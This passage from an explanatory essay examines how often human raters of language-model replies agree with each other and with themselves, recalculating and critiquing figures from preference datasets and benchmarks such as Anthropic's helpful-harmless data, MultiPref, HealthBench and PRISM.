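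The same limit applies when a language model stands in for the rater. AlpacaFarm, a research framework from 2023, replaced crowdworkers with prompted language models at about a forty-fifth of the cost. The AlpacaFarm paper describes the agreement between these simulated raters and humans as high. This has to mean high relative to how often humans agree with each other, because even a perfect imitation of the typical rater can't agree with every rater when raters disagree among themselves.

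### Anthropic's helpful-harmless data

Bai and colleagues chose raters very differently from OpenAI. They recruited workers in the United States from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and others from Upwork. At one point, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep by reading samples of workers' conversations with the models, on the theory that people who write well and ask interesting questions also judge replies well. They did not select workers by how often they agreed with anyone, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for less checking.

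Workers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from it. The first two rounds produced about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. Workers also marked the strength of each preference, and the researchers discarded the weakest ones, so the data contains no ties.

Leaving out close calls usually raises agreement, as it did in MT-Bench. Even so, when Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 of these comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's figures.

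The 63% figure is an uncertain measure of the whole dataset's quality. With 320 examples, sampling error alone gives a range of about 58% to 68%. The researchers also suspected that they had drawn a poor sample, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. This suggests that the 320 comparisons were harder than usual or had noisier labels. Part of the gap between 63% and 73% may also reflect training rather than better judgment, because OpenAI had taught its raters to choose as its researchers did, while Anthropic had let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" mean.

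If one reply in each pair was really better and the researchers always picked it, the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time on this sample. If the researchers and the crowdworkers erred equally often and independently, the error rate was at least 24.5%. If the researchers erred on 10% of the pairs and all pairs were equally hard, the crowdworkers' error rate was about 34%. But some of these disagreements were surely not errors, because there was no agreed definition of a helpful reply.

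The crowdworkers' preference for replies with dead links is better evidence of error. A reward model trained on their labels also scored a fluent but wrong reply much higher than one in which the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a Google search. The question was how American presidential elections work. The wrong reply confidently described the Electoral College, but put the number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win at 250, when the real numbers are 538 and 270.

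This was the worst of three confident mistakes that the reward model made on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In all three, it preferred a sophisticated but misleading reply to an admission of ignorance. The error here was the reward model's rather than a human rater's, and unfamiliar style may have contributed to it, because Anthropic's researchers wrote both replies and the model had trained only on text from language models. A hurried crowdworker might well have made the same choice, but we can't tell from this test.

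OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 model that used a web browser to answer questions, gave raters more help with facts by attaching passages from the web pages it had used. Raters could then judge whether an answer was accurate without researching the question themselves. A rater with the right passage would have noticed the missing 268 electors. The passages don't guarantee a correct judgment, though, because a web page can be wrong and a model can leave out a page that contradicts it.

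### Students judge the Anthropic data again

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) of the University of Birmingham had new raters judge 720 comparisons from the same data, half from the helpful part and half from the harmless part. The raters were 33 students on a graduate computer science course, and two of them judged each comparison. They could choose either reply or neither, and the instructions deliberately let them decide what made a reply good.

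In one conversation from the Anthropic data, a user insists on stealing a car and doesn't care that it is illegal. Both replies refuse. One repeats that theft is illegal and dangerous and suggests Uber or Lyft, while the other says that the law exists for a reason and that everyone would be better off following it. A rater who values a practical alternative will probably pick the first, and one who finds the suggestion silly may pick the second or neither.

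Two students gave the same answer on 59% of the comparisons. Agreement rises to 81% if a vote for "neither" counts as compatible with any other vote, so they chose opposite replies on the remaining 19%. The weighted kappa was 0.40.

We can use these numbers to estimate agreement without ties, which allows a fairer comparison with OpenAI's summary data:

- The students agreed on 59% of comparisons and chose opposite replies on 19%. On the other 22%, exactly one of them chose neither.
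- "Neither" made up 20% of all votes. The 22% accounts for 11 of those 20 points, so both students must have chosen neither on about 9% of comparisons.
- That leaves about 50% on which both picked the same reply. Among comparisons where both had a preference, they agreed on 50 out of every 69, or about 72%.

This is almost the same as the 72% that OpenAI's trained raters reached on Reddit summaries. It suggests that the Anthropic comparisons are not unusually hard to agree on, and that the 63% is due more to the particular sample or to differences between crowdworkers and researchers. The evidence is indirect, though. The students all took the same course and attended the same one-hour training session, which may have made them more alike than a crowdworker and an Anthropic researcher. The study compares the students only with each other, so it can't show how many of the original labels were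 wrong.

The students also scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. The preferences implied by these scores matched between students on 54% of comparisons, or 86% with ties counted as compatible, and the weighted kappa was 0.38. These results are close to those for direct comparisons. Developers often prefer comparisons because they expect people to find them easier than scoring, but Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that people do. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by that student's own scores only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students made the same choice.

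The two formats seemed to produce disagreement on different items, as the correlation between the sizes of the disagreements was only 0.2. The researchers concluded that difficulty depends more on the format than on the replies, which seems too strong because two raters per item give a very rough measure of how hard an item is. If the same half of the items were hard in both formats, and students tossed coins on those and always agreed on the rest, whether they disagreed in one format would correlate with whether they disagreed in the other at only 0.33.

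The researchers also recommend filtering out the comparisons with the largest disagreements. Removing these, roughly 13% of the total, raised the weighted kappa for the strength and direction of preferences from 0.43 to 0.72, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement, and it does not remove errors that raters share.

### The figures side by side

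Meta's figures for Llama 2, a 2023 model family, come from an evaluation of the finished models, not from the comparisons used to train them. Meta used Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, and got values from 0.37 to 0.55. These values can't be ranked against the percentages in the table, because partial credit and a longer scale rule out a simple conversion to agreement rates. With only two balanced labels, they would correspond to agreement rates of about 69% to 78%.

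| Data | Who judged the same items | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, training data | Two raters | Left out | 72% |
| Reddit summaries, training data | Rater and researcher | Left out | 73% ± 3% |
| Reddit summaries, one small model | Rater and researcher | Left out | 77% ± 2% |
| Reddit summaries, one small model | Two researchers | Left out | 73% ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | Two screened raters | Allowed when ranking, dropped in training | 72.6% ± 1.5% |
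| InstructGPT | Two held-out raters | Allowed when ranking | 77.3% ± 1.3% |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | Crowdworker and researcher | Weakest preferences dropped | About 63% |
| Anthropic data, judged again in 2025 | Two students | Counted as a third answer | 59% |
| The same | Two students | Left out | About 72% (calculated) |
| Llama 2 evaluation | Several raters | Depends on the scale | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |

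When ties are excluded, most agreement rates fall between 72% and 77%, although the raters ranged from trained contractors to students and the tasks from Reddit summaries to open conversation. Human agreement is not fixed at this level. On the summaries alone, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on who judged which pairs, so a company could change its average by several points just by changing the mix of comparisons.

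Outsiders can't easily tell whether these rates still hold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have published comparable figures for the human comparisons behind their 2025 and 2026 models. NVIDIA, which is more open than most, released its HelpSteer3 data in 2025 and described its raters and their instructions. But the HelpSteer3 team kept only the three raters who agreed most on each item, so agreement among the remaining labels will be higher than it was among all the raters.

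## Crowdworkers and experts judging the same outputs

Raters might agree more often if they knew more about the subject. The figures so far can't show whether this is true, because most projects used only one kind of rater, each on its own set of replies. A fair test would have crowdworkers and experts judge the same replies, and few public datasets allow this.

### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 10,461 comparisons between two replies, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the four worked independently and recorded which reply was more helpful, more truthful, less harmful and better overall. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant domain, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). All the raters came from the online platform Prolific. Zhang and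 colleagues report 189 raters, while *ResponseRank* reports 227.

A graduate degree helps less with some of MultiPref's prompts, such as the question about gold and silver necklaces or the "Jabberwocky" recipe for refried beans, than with others.

HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States, engaged by NVIDIA's contractor, Scale AI, and had no expert group. The team removed prompts containing code because these raters lacked the expertise to judge them. Three raters scored each reply for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and two more scored it if the first three differed widely. A rater's preference between two replies is the difference between the scores that rater gave them.

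Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and calculated a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. The kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Raters favored different replies, with at least one rater feeling strongly, on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. Raters had strong preferences in both directions on 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's.

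MultiPref, the dataset with experts, has the lower kappa, but this doesn't show that experts agree less. The two datasets used different prompts, replies and ways of recording a preference. MultiPref's kappa also mixes the two groups, since four of the six possible pairs among its four raters consist of one expert and one crowdworker.

The 0.389 is lower than the kappas for helpfulness in the *HelpSteer2* paper itself, which started at 0.465, rose to 0.706 during the project and ended at 0.791. One of the two main reasons for the gap is that much of the rise came from removing labels. The team clarified its guidelines, but it also kept only the three raters who agreed most on each reply, and the contractor removed people who often disagreed with others. About half of all the labels were left out of the final dataset, and Zhang and colleagues put the disagreements back in.

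Second, two raters may both give two replies high scores but disagree about which is better. Suppose that raters' scores for the same reply correlate at 0.706, and that scores for two replies to the same prompt correlate at 0.5, whether they come from one rater or two. The difference between one rater's scores for the two replies then correlates with the other rater's difference at only (0.706 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.41. This lower correlation matters more to a developer who trains a reward model on comparisons.

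### Two experts against two crowdworkers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), an August preprint, separates MultiPref's crowdworkers from its experts. The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. They answered on a five-point scale, and the paper does not specify whether "slightly better" and "clearly better" count as different answers when both experts prefer the same reply. If they do, the experts preferred different replies less often than the figure suggests. The paper also gives no matching figure for the two crowdworkers, so we can't tell which group agreed more.

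Jha needed one label from each group to compare them, and a pair of raters who disagree has no majority label. The main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 items (27.6% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups' labels differed on 23.6% of these items. The experts chose one reply and the crowdworkers chose the other on 9.2%, and only one group called a tie on the remaining 14.4%.

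These items are probably easier than average, since raters within each group agreed on them. Jha therefore treats 9.2% as a minimum. But the result for the whole dataset depends on what one does with the other 7,576 items, where at least one group was split:

| Label for a split group | Labels differ | Groups choose opposite replies | Ranking of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, item left out | 23.6% | 9.2% | Same |
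| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | Same |
| A if anyone chose it, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | Same |
| B if anyone chose it, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | Same |
| A if anyone chose it, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | Four models move |

The 2.5% and 9.2% rates count the same reversals, about 265 items on which the two groups chose opposite replies. If every split within a group counts as a tie, the groups can choose opposite replies only when both are unanimous. Including the split items therefore adds no reversals but raises the total to 10,461 items, which lowers the rate from 9.2% to 2.5%.

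The 29.8% figure results mostly from the rule used to calculate it. If one expert chooses A, the other chooses B and both crowdworkers choose B, the rule treats the experts as preferring A and counts a reversal, even though three of the four raters chose B. This can happen often in MultiPref because its labels favor B over A by 1.78 to 1. The 9.2% figure is the most informative of these because it doesn't depend on such a rule.

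### Does 9.2% show that experts want something different?

Four raters from a single group would produce reversals too. Suppose we split four such raters at random into two pairs, and any two of them agree on 72% of comparisons, leaving out ties, as OpenAI's summary raters did. We then keep only the items on which both pairs agree internally. If all items are equally hard and raters err independently, the pairs choose opposite replies on 7.6% of the items we kept. If raters all agree on some items and choose at random on the rest, the figure is 12.1%.

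Excluding items that one of Jha's groups called a tie raises the 9.2% to at least 10.7%, which is still within this range. Ordinary disagreement could therefore account for all the reversals. Jha does not report such a baseline, but anyone with the data could check whether an expert and a crowdworker agree less often than two experts or two crowdworkers do.

The paper's second comparison has the same problem. On 246 MT-Bench comparisons, the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite replies 8.5% of the time. Most MT-Bench comparisons had only two ratings, so each group's label probably often came from one person. Pairs of individual MT-Bench raters disagreed on 33% to 37% of votes, so the 30.5% rate is little evidence that authors and experts had different standards.

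There is better evidence that experts and crowdworkers favor slightly different models. Switching from expert to crowdworker labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. If each model appeared in a third of the comparisons, these shifts are roughly twice what chance would produce, although the rule for split groups may have contributed to them.

### Why the rankings stayed the same

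Despite these shifts, the six models ranked in the same order under both sets of labels. Each win rate averages thousands of comparisons, so reversals in opposite directions largely cancel out, and most of the models were far enough apart that the remaining differences did not change their order. From top to bottom, the gaps between adjacent models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points.

Two neighboring models change places only if the difference between their shifts in score exceeds the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The two models that were 0.8 points apart therefore had a 38% chance of swapping, but they did not swap.

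With more models in the same range, the gaps between them would be smaller. Ten evenly spaced models would be 2.2 points apart, and Jha puts the chance that at least one moves at 86%. For twenty models, the chance is 99.97%.

These probabilities are less certain than they look. Jha supports them by noting that the same formula gives 28% for six models, which matches the result of repeatedly resampling the real data. But the formula's 28% assumes evenly spaced models, while the resampling used the real gaps. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 61%, and the closest pair alone would account for 38%, so the match looks like a coincidence. A change of raters still seems likely to reorder a ranking of ten or more closely spaced models, because small gaps are easily reversed, but the 86% is a rough estimate.

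*Whose Gold?* is the work of one independent researcher, and it has other unresolved problems. For example, split groups count as ties in one passage, but in another the ranking uses the rule that puts A first. The analysis is worth repeating with the original labels before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

### Trained staff against the general public

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller test at the Chinese company Baichuan. Two groups judged 209 pairs of replies to prompts that included general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. One group was made up of highly educated employees with several rounds of labeling training, and the other of outside raters hired from the general public. Both groups marked the first reply in each pair as better than, worse than or as good as the second.

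The groups gave the same label to 70% of the pairs and opposite labels to 4.5%, or about nine pairs. When the researchers set aside the "equally good" labels, the groups matched on 77% and gave opposite labels to 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% must be pairs that one group still rated as equal. When both groups had a preference, they therefore agreed on about 92% of pairs (77 out of every 83.5).

That is far above the 72% to 77% typical of the early preference datasets. The prompts probably helped, since many questions about mathematics and general knowledge have a right answer. Each group's label may also combine the views of several people, which would remove some individual mistakes. The paper doesn't report how many people judged each pair.

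The paper's main text calls the employees "domain experts", but the appendix describes training in labeling, not knowledge of particular subjects. This makes the test closer to OpenAI's comparisons between raters and researchers than to MultiPref. It suggests that outsiders seldom reverse the choices of trained staff on questions like these, but it isn't evidence that they could replace a pharmacist or a lawyer as a rater.

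### Physicians

Physicians often disagree about model replies, even though they know far more about the replies they judge than most raters do. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians read a conversation, a model's reply and a written criterion, then marked whether the reply met the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

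Exactly two physicians judged almost every case, so two physicians agreed about 78% of the time. However, 77% of the judgments were "met", and random judgments in that proportion would match 65% of the time. This gives a kappa of about 0.38, lower than the 0.45 calculated for InstructGPT's raters.

Borgohain and Mariathas also cite the original HealthBench paper's range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians. The overall rate of simple agreement is above 75%, so that range must come from a different measure or a different selection of cases.

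A few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also agreed no better in what seemed to be their own specialty, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person received.

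The paper attributes 81.8% of the variation in labels to individual cases and treats nearly all of this as noise in physicians' judgment. This overstates the noise because the statistical model has no term for the quality of a particular reply. If two physicians agree that one reply passes and another fails, the difference between the replies also counts toward the 81.8%. Disagreement on 22% of cases implies that about 61% of the variation in labels comes from physicians judging the same case differently.

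What did matter was whether the prompt left something out. Other physicians had sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty in them:

- On prompts with missing context or ambiguous wording, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases.
- On prompts where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%.
- On prompts with neither problem, they disagreed on 13.2%.

If a patient asks about a dose without giving an age or weight, one physician may accept a general answer, while another expects the model to ask for these details. A better-qualified physician wouldn't know them either, so fuller prompts might reduce disagreement more than better-qualified raters would. The effect is modest, though, since this classification explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

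Physicians disagree when they diagnose patients as well as when they rate chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% on borderline cases of abnormal cells. Some of the disagreement in HealthBench may therefore come from differences in medical judgment rather than from the task of rating a model.

### Other professionals

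*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, slide decks and engineering designs. Professionals in each occupation compared unlabeled pieces of work, usually one by a model and one by a human expert. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and the professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

In this 70.8%, a pair of ratings counts as half an agreement when one rater chooses a winner and the other calls a tie. If 20% of pairs were like this, for example, only 60.8% would have matched exactly, and in the other 19.2% the raters would have chosen opposite winners. Random votes would score at least 50% on this measure, so the result is again a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

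GDPval's professional graders, with an hour per comparison, agreed no more often than contractors who judged Reddit summaries, but they had a harder job. A legal document offers more to weigh than a summary of a relationship problem, and the professionals also considered style, format and appearance. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. As models approach professional quality, the comparisons get harder, and expertise may only keep agreement from falling.

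Professionals can agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow enough. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three raters who knew the field checked whether a model's work met specific criteria. Pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.996. The researchers expected this because the criteria were things like a calculated value within a stated tolerance, a required field or a particular format. They had also selected criteria about facts, numbers and structure for this test.

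HealthBench's physicians also worked from written criteria, but many of those criteria required them to judge whether the reply was good enough. "The total is within 1% of the correct value" leaves much less to decide than "the reply asks for the right information". The difference between 78% and 99.8% agreement is probably due more to the criteria than to the experts. But if a criterion contains the wrong total, careful raters will all mark a correct answer as wrong.

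Medical studies are also starting to measure individual experts more carefully. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three chief physicians in China independently grade replies to 159 items. It compared each physician with the shared judgment of the other two, and brought in a fourth physician when those two disagreed. No physician's own vote counted toward the standard they were measured against, unlike in MT-Bench's majority figures.

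### When the crowdworker asks a chatbot

Comparing crowdworkers with experts assumes that both make their own judgments. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on recorded keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognize model-written text.

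Later studies found similar rates on Prolific, the platform that supplied MultiPref's raters. In a follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model for a summary when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this rate by about half. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) asked Prolific workers directly, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions.

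All three studies concerned writing, where pasting in a chatbot's answer saves the most effort, so we can't infer from these figures how many raters use a chatbot to compare replies. Choosing between two short replies takes one click, so raters have less to gain from a chatbot, though a long technical reply might tempt them to ask for help. Chatbot use would also be harder to detect in comparisons, because a click leaves no text to classify and hardly any keystrokes to record. Written justifications, like those NVIDIA required for HelpSteer3-Preference, leave some text to examine.

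Chatbot use could make raters seem more reliable than they are. Suppose two raters normally agree 72% of the time, and a third of raters start copying the same chatbot, which always gives the same answer for a given item. Suppose the chatbot also agrees with other raters 72% of the time. Both raters will be copying on one item in nine, and they will always agree on those, so overall agreement rises to about 75%. The labels become more accurate only if the chatbot judges better than the people who copied it.

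Jha's results may hint at such copying. Three open-weight language models agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers more often than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, possibly because crowdworkers consulted chatbots more often than experts did. Jha suggests instead that developers may have trained the models on crowdworkers' preferences. Neither explanation has been tested. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern at Baichuan, where it judged 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the trained staff and the outside raters had disagreed about them. It matched the trained staff on 64% of the pairs and the outside raters on 44%.

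## How often raters contradict their own earlier judgments

Most agreement rates compare different raters, but a project can also give one rater the same item twice. When the rater's two labels differ, at least one is wrong if the item has a right answer. If it has no right answer, the rater had no stable preference, and a reward model trained on either label would learn a preference the rater might not have expressed on another day.

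For items with two possible labels and one right answer, the error rate is at least half the reversal rate, just as it is at least half the disagreement rate for two raters. Repeated ratings don't give a useful maximum, because a rater who is always fooled by replies with dead links makes the same mistake twice. A rater who remembers the first answer may also repeat it to seem consistent.

Repeated comparisons can also help explain why raters disagree with each other. Suppose one rater would choose reply A with probability *p* each time it came up, and another with probability *q*. The chance that they disagree equals the average chance that each reverses their own choice on a repeat, plus (p − q)². The first term measures each rater's inconsistency, and the second measures lasting differences between them in knowledge, taste or how they read the instructions. InstructGPT's raters disagreed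 on 27.4% of comparisons. Inconsistency would explain all of that disagreement if they would also have reversed on 27.4% of repeats, and none of it if they would never have reversed.

Few datasets allow this calculation because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the more widely used preference datasets. The data from the students who judged Anthropic's comparisons again come fairly close to allowing it. Their choices matched their own scores about as often as they matched another student's choices. This would mean that nearly all of their disagreement came from individual students being inconsistent, but the change of format between choosing and scoring may have caused some of the mismatches.

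### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talk to language models and score the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both use a scale of about 100 points. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

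| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar prompts | 683 | 673 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

They chose a threshold of 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of the score shifts. If the shifts follow a bell curve around zero, a threshold of one standard deviation flags about a third of pairs no matter how consistent the raters are.

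The two PRISM rates can both be correct, because the median rater's rate can exceed the pooled rate when a few consistent raters contribute most of the pairs. For example, if one rater has 80 pairs and no inconsistencies, and four others each have three inconsistencies in five pairs, the pooled rate is 12% and the median is 60%.

The two rates more likely describe different sets of pairs. A robustness check in the paper's appendix, at the same similarity threshold, lists 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. That is close to the median of 56.4%, though the paper doesn't explain how the 683 pairs relate to the larger set. The reported average difference of 23.7 points also fits the larger set better. If only 136 of the 683 pairs were at least 15 points apart, those 136 would have to differ by about 59 points on average to produce that average, and the 44 that the researchers examined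 closely differed by only 35.

Neither rate measures how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers matched the prompts but not the replies. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the rater scored two different replies, which may have deserved different scores. The other 65 pairs had identical replies. If all 547 steady pairs also had identical replies, raters contradicted themselves in 10.6% of the pairs where both prompt and reply were the same. That is the minimum, and the rate could be much higher, because the paper doesn't report how many of the steady pairs had identical replies.

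### Forty-four identical exchanges

In 44 cases the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues read these cases and sorted them by the likely cause:

- In 25 cases (57%), they concluded that the rater had no preference to report. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An accurate answer about burying a geocache, a container hidden for other people to find, got 89 and 15 from the same rater.
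- In 14 cases (32%), the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
- In four cases (9%), the rater seemed confused or inattentive. One reply only repeated the prompt, and got 47 and 1.
- In one case, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view. The model had agreed with a political statement about insurrections, and the reply got 63 and 85.

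The clearest errors are the 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt and the 15 for the geocache answer, which was an accurate explanation. The three scores for the greeting can't all reflect the same preference, but it is difficult to say which one was wrong.

The percentages are shares of the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that 57% of all PRISM ratings lack a preference behind them. They are also only a rough breakdown of those cases. The greeting alone produces three pairs of scores, all far enough apart to count as inconsistent, so it may account for three of the 44 cases. The researchers also used the type of content to help decide the cause of each inconsistency. This largely explains why they classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, their term for answers with no preference behind them.

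Some of the scores may not contradict each other. Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations. If so, a rater who scored the same reply, "You're welcome!", 100 in one conversation and 50 in another may have been rating the advice that came before it. This explanation is less convincing for an opening greeting.

### When wording changes a harm score

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the 673 cases come from seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher decided that three of these pairs asked for the same thing in different words. Their results are more informative than the overall rate:

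| What both prompts ask about | Within 15 points | 16–30 points apart | More than 30 apart | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 89.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 63.3% | 14.4% | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 58.2% | 17.6% | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Across the three pairs, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One rater gave one of the two reactor prompts a score of 100 and the other a score of 0.

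The security pair is probably better evidence that raters are inconsistent than the reactor pair. Its two averages were almost equal, so raters who scored one wording much higher were balanced by others who did the opposite. The reactor averages differed by 15 points, which suggests that many raters saw the same difference between the prompts. One prompt mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximizing power output, and a person who knows little about reactors might reasonably find the first more worrying.

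For the other four pairs, the researcher expected one prompt to score higher, for instance because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. In about 106 of these 392 cases, the rater did score that prompt more than 15 points higher. The headline figure of 240 inconsistencies includes these cases, although the raters did what the researcher expected. Excluding them lowers the count to about 134. The main text and the appendix define the categories differently, but only the appendix's definitions fit the total of 240. In 31 cases, the rater scored the supposedly worse prompt more than 15 points lower, which is harder to defend.

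Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which about 13% of the 15 participants, or two people, gave scores at least 15 points apart to prompts with the same meaning. Yet the average scores shifted by a mean of 17.7 points across the two pairs of prompts, and the reported spread implies a shift of about 26 points or more for one pair. Two people out of 15 could hardly have caused shifts that large, so at least one of these figures seems doubtful.

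### Could it just be inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters contradicted themselves because they weren't paying attention. They report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently, and that they vary with wording and content. The PluriHarms pairs partly support this. If raters had been clicking at random throughout, they should have contradicted themselves about as often on Goldman Sachs as on reactors, but large differences were almost five times as common on reactors.

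The reply is weaker for PRISM because 18 of the 44 identical exchanges were greetings, thanks and similar messages, which a bored rater would skim. A rater who passes an attention check can still move the slider carelessly when rating a greeting.

If raters contradict themselves because they are inattentive, a project can pay for more careful work, but if they have no opinion about greetings, it would do better to leave greetings out. Screening raters by demographic, ideological or psychological traits probably wouldn't help in either case, because the researchers found that these traits explained little or none of the differences in inconsistency.

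### Do inconsistent raters change the majority label?

According to the paper, dropping the more inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, and the researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that person's scores. The calculation involves no repeated items, so "inconsistent" here doesn't mean that a rater scored the same prompt differently the second time.

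A rater who gives 90 to every prompt that mentions self-injury, including one from someone who wants to avoid the risks, counts as consistent on this measure. Another who gives that prompt 20 and a dangerous request 95 counts as less consistent, but may have read the prompts more carefully. Raters like the second would also tend to give lower scores, which could explain at least part of why the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the gap to mean that unstable judgments are biased toward permissiveness.

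The 18.6% is uncertain. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and used a score of 50 as the cutoff for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, 17 labels changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. If PluriHarms has about 150 prompts, the 18.6% may combine both counts, since 28 is close to 18.6% of 150. In that case, dropping the inconsistent raters alone changed only about 11% of the labels.

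Some labels would flip no matter which raters were dropped, because prompts near the cutoff can easily cross it. If 45% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, a majority of a random group of five will call it harmful about 41% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many labels flip when a random half of the raters is left out, and it leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

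### Changing a vote after reading GPT-4's reasons

In the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, raters who disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases after seeing its reasoning. In another 41%, they found the reasoning reasonable but kept their vote, and in the remaining 25% they considered it wrong.

Raters and GPT-4 voted differently about a third of the time, so raters were willing to change roughly 12% of all their votes. If the published agreement rates already include the changed votes, the share could be as high as 18%.

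Some of these changed votes probably corrected errors, since a rater may have missed that a reply ignored half of the question. But raters saw arguments only against their own vote, so the experiment also measures how persuasive GPT-4 was. The study describes no control group of raters who voted again without reading an argument, or after reading one that supported their first vote.

GPT-4's arguments could also be wrong. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The answer is 19, but GPT-4 worked through the algebra, counted 20 and chose the reply that said 20. An argument like this could easily have persuaded a rater who had correctly chosen the other reply to switch. Raters could see a reference solution for some questions, including mathematical ones, which would have protected them from this mistake on those questions.

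When two replies were close, GPT-4 could argue for either one, depending on their order. For example, when it compared two replies about business etiquette in Japan, it found whichever came first more detailed. In a test with pairs of very similar replies, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. A rater who changed their vote after reading GPT-4's reasons might therefore have kept it if the replies had appeared in the other order.

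### Asking again weeks or months later

Survey respondents also give inconsistent answers over time. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse in which people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. They acknowledge that comparing two concrete replies is often easier than stating a view on government policy, so rates from political surveys may not apply to ordinary preference comparisons.

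A systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that language technology papers rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) examined this question for hate speech in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. They point out that most work implicitly assumes an annotator's labels stay the same over time, although people's judgments rarely do.

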